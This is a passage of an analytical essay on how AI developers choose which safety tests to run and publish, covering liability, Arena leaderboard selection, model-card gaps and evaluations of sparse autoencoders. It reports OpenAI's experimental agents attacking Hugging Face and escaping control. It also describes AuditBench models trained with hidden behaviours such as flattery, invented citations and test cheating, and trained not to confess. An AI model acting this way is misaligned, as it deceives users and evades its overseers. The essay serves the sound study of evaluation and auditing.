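The central assumption, that buyers can't tell "untested" from "tested and failed", fits AI better than it might seem to, because buyers rarely know which safety tests a large developer has run, even though everyone knows it runs some. The empty cells in Stanford HAI's table illustrate this. The relevant *t* is the share of developers that have run a particular test, which may be low even if every developer tests something.

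Other assumptions fit safety methods better than they fit models. Withholding a score protects a developer only while nobody else can get the result. Outsiders can test a model that is on public sale, so the protection is temporary. A developer can withhold the score of a monitoring system for longer if the system runs entirely inside the company, but outsiders also can't check any score the company publishes for it.

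In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the people who buy the product are also the people it harms, so they have reason to be suspicious when the seller doesn't disclose its risks. Buyers and victims are roughly the same people when a chatbot invents legal citations. But if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims won't be customers. Customers may therefore care little about a missing score on a pathogen test, or even a bad one. For such risks, developers probably have more to fear from regulators and courts than from lost sales.

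The models also leave out one of the best reasons to test, which is to find and fix faults. In the earlier example, a test is worth nothing to a developer that must publish. If the developer could raise any low score to 0.5 at a cost of 0.1, and only had to publish the final score, it would fix any product that scored below 0.4, and the test would be worth 0.08. AI developers can often retrain a system before release, so a duty to publish should discourage testing less than the simple model predicts. It should discourage testing most where developers don't know how to fix the faults they might find.

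### Liability for known faults

Knowing about a fault can also cost a company money in court. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that product liability depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it, and that punitive damages depend on whether the company knew and sold the product anyway. They add that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", and they expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it.

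Again with invented figures, suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. The developer expects to pay $10 million in damages if it unknowingly releases a flawed model, and $40 million if it knows about the flaw and releases the model anyway. If it could fix the flaw for $5 million, testing would reduce its expected costs from $2 million to $1 million. But if the only remedy were to cancel a release worth $60 million, it would still release the model, and testing would raise its expected costs from $2 million to $8 million. Liability of this kind encourages developers to test for flaws that are cheap to fix but discourages them from looking for those that are expensive to fix.

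Social media companies have seen their own research used against them. Court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts allege that Meta shut down a 2020 study after it found evidence that Facebook harmed users' mental health, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta was ordered to pay $375 million after a New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that it had misled the public about safety and failed to protect children from sexual predators (Harvard Gazette, 2026). A Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over addictive features.

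Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said Meta's internal research seemed to contradict its public statements. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) concludes that AI companies must now ask whether to keep funding such research or suppress it.

AI developers are facing similar cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The case concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The attorney general's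 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

A lawyer could read that as a warning against keeping records of dangerous behaviour. But the California Attorney General also criticises OpenAI for knowing too little. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and the complaint cites this as evidence of poor monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they suggest that ignorance may be a weak defence.

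The law can also hold companies responsible for what they should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes the internal documents in the social media trials as evidence of constructive knowledge. In the example above, if a court would award $40 million against a developer that should have tested, ignorance no longer saves money, and testing for the fixable flaw saves $7 million. Test records can also help a defendant. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to keep them as "a crucial defense", and VandeHei and Allen expect developers to argue in court that they warned people often and worked to reduce the harm.

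Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that this removes the trade-off between testing and publishing. Customers expect compensation, so they don't need to avoid a product with a bad test result, and the company wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. Strict liability has this effect only if the company can afford the damages, which is doubtful if the company is a small startup or the catastrophe is very large.

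Developers might also test more if they had some control over what outsiders publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, argues that limits on publication reduce legal and reputational risk and so may make developers more willing to take part. One option it describes would let a developer block the findings but still require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Buyers would then know that a result existed, which is necessary for unravelling, so a developer that blocked the findings would find it harder to pass as one that had never tested.

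## How developers select which results to publish

A developer that can hide a bad score can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Arena's ranking by user votes, then called Chatbot Arena. The ranking measures what users like, not safety, but it leaves an unusually good record of who tested what.

### The best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 2 million of these head-to-head votes with the ranking's history from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also uses about 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity, to work out who made the anonymous models.

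Some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and then chose which to release. If they dropped a version, its score never appeared. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. Google tested 10 between January and March, and a smaller company, Reka, tested one. The team found no unreleased versions from academic labs. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models are also ranked on Arena, and they started investigating because one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles.

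Publishing only the best score exaggerates quality because every score contains some luck. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that their scores differ only through random error. On average, the best score will then be about 2 standard deviations above the true value, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the error. For *n* versions with normally distributed errors, the expected excess in standard deviations is:

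∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one version having an error of x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others have smaller errors.

Cohere's models had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The standard deviation falls as votes accumulate, so the table also shows the result when it is 5 points.

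| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score (standard deviations) | Excess in points if the standard deviation is 5 | Excess in points if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Arena's actual ranking. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains an advantage.

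The paper's simulated estimates are less reliable. It gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another, which can't both be right. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the team assumed the versions would vary. Arena put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table if the standard deviation is 5.

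Arena added that the boost disappears as new votes come in. If a model is rated 10 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the excess to about 5.

But versions of a model usually do differ in quality, and the part of the gain that comes from those differences lasts. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 36 points above the average version, and about 25 of those points would remain after any number of new votes. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

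Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters. Meta had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to them, and Arena later had to add the publicly available version separately. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

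### Unequal data and new rules

Private testing also gives developers training data, because each version they test collects questions from users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to the real ranking.

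Arena also said that open models get 40.9% of the battles, while the paper's figure seemed to be about 9%. Most of the gap comes from definitions, since the paper's lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

Arena denies favouring large developers. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It has since changed some rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often in July 2025. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model that its developer tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

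The label helps account for luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three.

It is harder to show that developers distort their benchmark results in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and once from ten that they hadn't. If developers were tuning their models to tests or reporting scores selectively, the models should look better on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant (the p-values averaged 0.22), though a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

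Developers also drop tests for innocent reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The strongest models do so well on these tests that the scores no longer distinguish them.

### What safety reports leave out

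Most large developers publish a report, often called a model card or system card, on a new model's safety tests. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, readers need to know what it can do without safeguards and how often it still helps with them on.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR AI, examines whether the documents for seven systems include test results both with and without safeguards. Only OpenAI's o1 had both. Anthropic reported tests of a version of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused, but none with the safeguards on. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, as did Alibaba for Qwen-2.5, though Alibaba's were basic. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1, and OpenAI had not yet published its report on the model behind Deep Research.

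The team then ran rough versions of both tests on four models, all of which are now old. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When the team turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the first test's results would think the two models equally risky.

Even the most detailed reports had large gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three of them, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. The documentation for individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented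 test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, at least in part, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

No report met the other seven criteria. For instance, none gave an example question or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion about the risk.

A high score on these tests suggests a more dangerous model, and two of the gaps made a model look less dangerous. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI used an easy multiple-choice form of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder form that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44%, up from 35% for o1.

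Neither case proves that the developers meant to mislead. The virology test's makers published their recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, and all three reports came out before the checklist. Many of the gaps would also be easy to fill, since each report included useful details that the others lacked.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined far more documents but left out biological and similar dangers. They graded 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on how well each reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ranged from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The team found outside evaluations by searching for each subject, so those evaluations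 were likely to cover that subject well, whereas a release report has to cover everything.

The change over time is stronger evidence of selection. Reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had reported these costs before, so difficulty doesn't explain the fall. The team interviewed ten people at model developers. One said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything", and another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Developers may also fear that energy figures would help rivals work out how much computing power they use. Reporting on bias, however, recovered in the third quarter of 2025.

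*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports an automated review of the documentation for 50 models. The documentation lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety, partly because the scoring gives safety subjects more weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

### Safety scores that improve without safety work

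A developer can also report safety tests that its next model will probably do better on anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper compares safety scores with capability scores to measure how easily this could happen.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between the models. This single number, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score. Finally, they checked whether a safety benchmark put the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

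ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

MT-Bench, a conversation test then used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena had a 62.1% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so by this measure MT-Bench was as much a capability test as they were. A developer could raise its score just by training a larger model.

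A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still reflect a real improvement, because more capable models may make fewer harmful mistakes, and their users benefit whatever the cause. But the score can't show that the developer did separate work on safety or that a particular safety method helped. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing useful could also have one.

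Later results were more mixed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their capability than to their rankings on other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, which suggests that more capable models tended to do worse. The developer of a leading model therefore has more reason to leave tests like these out of its published results. The team's main results held for models released before and after October 2024.

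Developers can also make a model look good by reporting only one kind of refusal test. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Reporting only the results on harmful requests therefore flatters a very cautious model, and reporting only those on harmless requests flatters a very permissive one.

Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the usual accuracy score counts both as the same mistake. Model rankings on that score matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched those on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias score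 for recent commercial releases. They may choose this one because it is familiar and cheap to run, but it is also convenient for a company whose models are getting better at reasoning.

### Why companies use different tests in private

Developers may rely on very different tests from the ones they publish. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). None used published benchmarks when evaluating the safety of deployed systems. Those in industry described internal tests based on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

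Companies have good reasons to keep some tests internal. They can update internal tests as users find new ways to misuse their models, whereas a published set of questions stays the same. One interviewee said a test question is only valid until you share it, because developers will soon train on it. User logs may also contain private conversations that a company shouldn't publish.

Builders of public tests get much less feedback. One put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any developer used it, so he lost the incentive to improve it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He also thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

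Interviews with five people can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and social media, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, but not weapons or deception. Still, the interviews suggest an explanation for private testing other than fear of bad scores, since a company might keep its most useful tests private even if it passed them all. Either way, outsiders don't see tests based on real use, which are probably among the most likely to reveal problems with a product.

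Li and colleagues suggest that companies publish descriptions of how they test, which would avoid exposing user logs or test questions. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the tests.

### Safety research that stays unpublished

Developers also keep some research on safety methods to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones.

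Critics argue that companies have selfish reasons to withhold safety research. A paper about an unsolved problem can attract bad publicity or new regulation, and a safety method that rivals lack can be a selling point. When a company keeps a method secret, other researchers may spend months rediscovering it, and rivals may release more capable models without it.

Developers probably leave much of their work unpublished for more ordinary reasons. A paper that describes a new way around a model's safeguards could help attackers. Writing up a result for outsiders takes time that a safety team could spend on its next project, and many internal results are unfinished or too minor for a paper. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company may withhold it as it would any other valuable technique.

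If companies withheld results mainly to protect their reputations, they would leave unfavourable results unpublished more often than favourable ones of similar importance. If cost were the main reason, the two rates would be about the same. Outsiders can't compare these rates without a list of the projects a company started, including those it never wrote up. The former DeepMind researchers' account suggests that reputation plays some part, but it concerns one company and doesn't show how many papers were affected.

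## Sparse autoencoders: who tested the method and what they found

In 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper complained that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had almost no benchmarks tied to practical use. He found four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and thought none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. Researchers usually made up a new measure for each paper, so they could choose one that made their method look good. Casper admitted that some of his earlier work had relied on weak stand-ins for usefulness.

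He and his colleagues had just built the kind of test he wanted. They planted 12 trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a fault that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever it sees a particular trigger. The team then ran nine interpretability methods that generate images meant to reveal the trigger, and asked people to pick the real trigger from a multiple-choice list. Because the team had planted the faults, it could score the methods against known answers. Several methods did badly, and even with the better ones, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

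Later in 2023, many interpretability researchers moved to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method that Casper's test didn't cover. Large developers and at least one startup invested in it, and there is a good record of who eventually tested it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304 numbers at each layer. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so we learn little from reading them one at a time. Many researchers suspect that the model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers. This would let it hold far more concepts than it has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

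An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers record the model's activations while it reads a lot of text, 500 million word pieces in their case.
2. An encoder turns each list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. For Gemma-2-2B the longer list had 73,728 entries, called features.
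3. A decoder gives each feature its own direction, *d*, and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations: x̂ = Σ zⱼ·dⱼ + b, where *b* is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|. The first part is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second penalises the SAE for using many features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose a model had only two activations and three concepts, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could be written as 1.2A + 1.6B or as 2C. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so the SAE learns to use C.

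Researchers then usually have another language model label each feature, for example as "legal terminology", based on the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also steer the original model by turning a feature up, and see how its answers change.

### Why developers and startups invested

Researchers can train an SAE without labelled examples, so they don't have to know what they are looking for. In principle, an SAE could reveal a deceptive plan that nobody had thought to test for. Some researchers hoped to get a complete list of a model's concepts and check it for dangerous ones.

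Anthropic published its first major SAE results in October 2023, on a very small model. In 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In September the startup Goodfire released a tool for reading and steering Meta's Llama 3. Its chief scientist, McGrath (2024), described the tool in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* as running on a "state-of-the-art SAE".

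During this period, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SAEBench* that it was unclear how such measures related to practical use, and proposed a shared set of seven measures instead. The first demanding comparisons with simpler methods had already appeared by then.

### Steering a model and detecting concepts

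The best-known of these is *AxBench*, published in January 2025 by a Stanford-led team including Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts. It tests two skills on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The first skill is detecting a concept in a text from the model's activations. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. SAEs averaged 0.695, while difference-in-means, a very simple baseline, averaged 0.942. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

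The second skill is steering the model to work a concept into its answers. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three grades makes the whole score zero, as happens when a model just repeats "baseball". SAEs averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for telling the model in plain English to include the concept.

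*AxBench* also introduced a competing method, ReFT-r1, which did well on both tasks. The researchers stood to gain if SAEs did badly, so that result would not embarrass them. But prompting beat ReFT-r1 at steering, and they had no special stake in prompting or difference-in-means. Open Philanthropy, a grant maker, provided part of their funding.

A better objection is that a language model wrote the feature labels, and some may be wrong. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to sports scores, steering with it may work perfectly and still score zero for baseball. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen at the Technical University of Denmark tried to correct this. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength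 separately for each feature.

On several forums, SAEs then scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better, but SAEs nearly matched it on the grade for including the concept, which suggests that the new labels did describe what the features do.

The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAEs were steered toward new and often simpler ones. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, so LoRA might have too. The approach also needs labelled posts, so it loses the main advantage of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled way of damaging a model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

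*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that turning up features linked to refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even when the requests were safe.

### Probes and a change of priorities at Google DeepMind

Researchers can train probes, like those used to detect lies, to answer many other questions about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE features than on raw activations. The two lead authors did the work through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

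They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers and chose conditions in which they thought SAEs should help. In some tests, the probe had as few as two training examples. In others, one answer was much rarer than the other, up to half the training labels were wrong, or the test questions differed from the training questions, for instance in language.

For most of these conditions, the team imagined a practitioner who trains five standard kinds of probe and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the chosen probe did better on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels or shifted questions, the team compared SAE probes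 directly with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the SAE probes again did no better.

How well SAE probes did depended heavily on the baselines. At first, they won on only 2.2% of datasets. When the team let them combine information from a whole passage instead of its last word, they won on 19.6%. The team then let an ordinary probe read the whole passage too, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. If they had stopped before that last step, they could have published a promising result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that such setbacks happened repeatedly and were discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

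A month later, Google DeepMind's own interpretability team published a similar result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they had put a lot of effort into SAEs and wanted to know whether the method could do anything useful today. They tested it on spotting harmful requests. They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks. The test set contained requests and jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with harmless requests that looked harmful.

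An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new requests. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

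SAEs did help the team find one flaw in its data. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have identified those examples just by detecting questions. Correcting this also benefited the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates how much SAEs helped.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They based this on several failures, including those in AxBench and the MATS study, but said they would keep SAEs as one tool among many. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems where researchers can measure progress.

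### What a failed probe proves

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has also worked on SAEs, argued that these probing results were weaker evidence than they seemed. He wrote that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a linear probe trains on labelled examples of exactly what it has to find, while an SAE has to describe everything in the model. He thought a fairer test would let people read the feature labels and decide which features a classifier should use or ignore.

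Another reader of DeepMind's post suggested that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. An SAE that captured the model's concept would do worse on the test but might be better at predicting the model's behavior. The reader proposed testing SAEs on how well they predict behavior instead, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAEs had lost narrowly. A large gap suggested to him that SAEs had missed the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because SAEs are bad at finding it. Probing alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

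### Tests with known features and random controls

Korznikov and colleagues addressed this in February 2026 by creating artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. An SAE that worked would find all 3,200. Earlier tests of this kind were much easier because they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one used 32 times as many.

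In a version where every feature was equally common, one of the four SAE designs, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of these features, and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign.

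An SAE can do this because a few common features account for most of the activity. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK found mostly common features, so the ones it missed hardly ever appeared. Missing them matters little to someone who wants a rough picture of the model, but it is a serious problem for someone looking for a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

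The team also ran a control on real models. They fixed parts of an SAE at random values, so that it could learn much less, and compared it with a fully trained one. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, against 0.87 for the partly random ones, on how easily a language model could interpret their features. They scored 0.72 against 0.69 on a probing test, and 0.72 against 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts. These small differences show that a good score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts, though they don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing.

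### Looking for behaviour that nobody has described

Defenders of SAEs have increasingly argued that the method is better suited to other tasks. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. But they argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and that this distinction explains why some results have been negative and others positive.

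In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russian interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

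SAEs did help in one case, where some of the models had a hidden dislike of AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs, which pointed it toward features about AI governance. With three other tools, it found the dislike 14 or 15 times. In a model that cheats on coding tests, SAE features pointed toward programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

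So the result may partly reflect the agent's limits, since a more capable investigator might have made better use of the same clues. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Goodfire had trained them on the ordinary version of Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The result still counts against the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, because the agent didn't know what it was looking for and cheaper tools helped it more than SAEs did.

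Most of the researchers who wrote AuditBench were Anthropic employees or members of its fellowship programme. The test reflected badly on SAEs, which Anthropic had pioneered and promoted, and on Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic had published a few months earlier and that several of the same people had built. The agent's success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read Petri's results. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that most of Petri's standard scenarios involve sabotage, which doesn't match the planted behaviours well. But another technique from earlier Anthropic research was among the three best tools, so the results weren't bad for the company overall.

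### What Goodfire has published

Goodfire had a bigger commercial stake in SAEs than the large developers did, because it built its early products on them. It trained SAEs for models including DeepSeek's R1, and its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* shows a hand-picked selection of their features, including some related to backtracking. Such examples show that some features make sense, but they don't show how many do or whether a simpler method would have found the same things.

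A single web search found no published test in which Goodfire's own SAEs lose to a simple baseline. The search may have missed one, and Goodfire may have run such tests privately.

McGrath replied publicly when DeepMind announced its change of priorities. In the exchange, which Marks reproduced, he said he preferred to talk about "interpreter models" rather than SAEs, because Goodfire cared about the goal and not the particular method. A startup that can change methods has less to lose if one of them fails a test. By February 2026 Goodfire had retired its SAE demonstration and the service that let programmers use it, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Companies retire products for many reasons, so this isn't an admission that the method failed.

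Goodfire also released its Llama SAEs for anyone to download in January 2025, which allowed AuditBench to test them a year later and report an unflattering result. A company that wanted to prevent hard tests of its SAEs would have kept them private.

### Why the hard tests took so long

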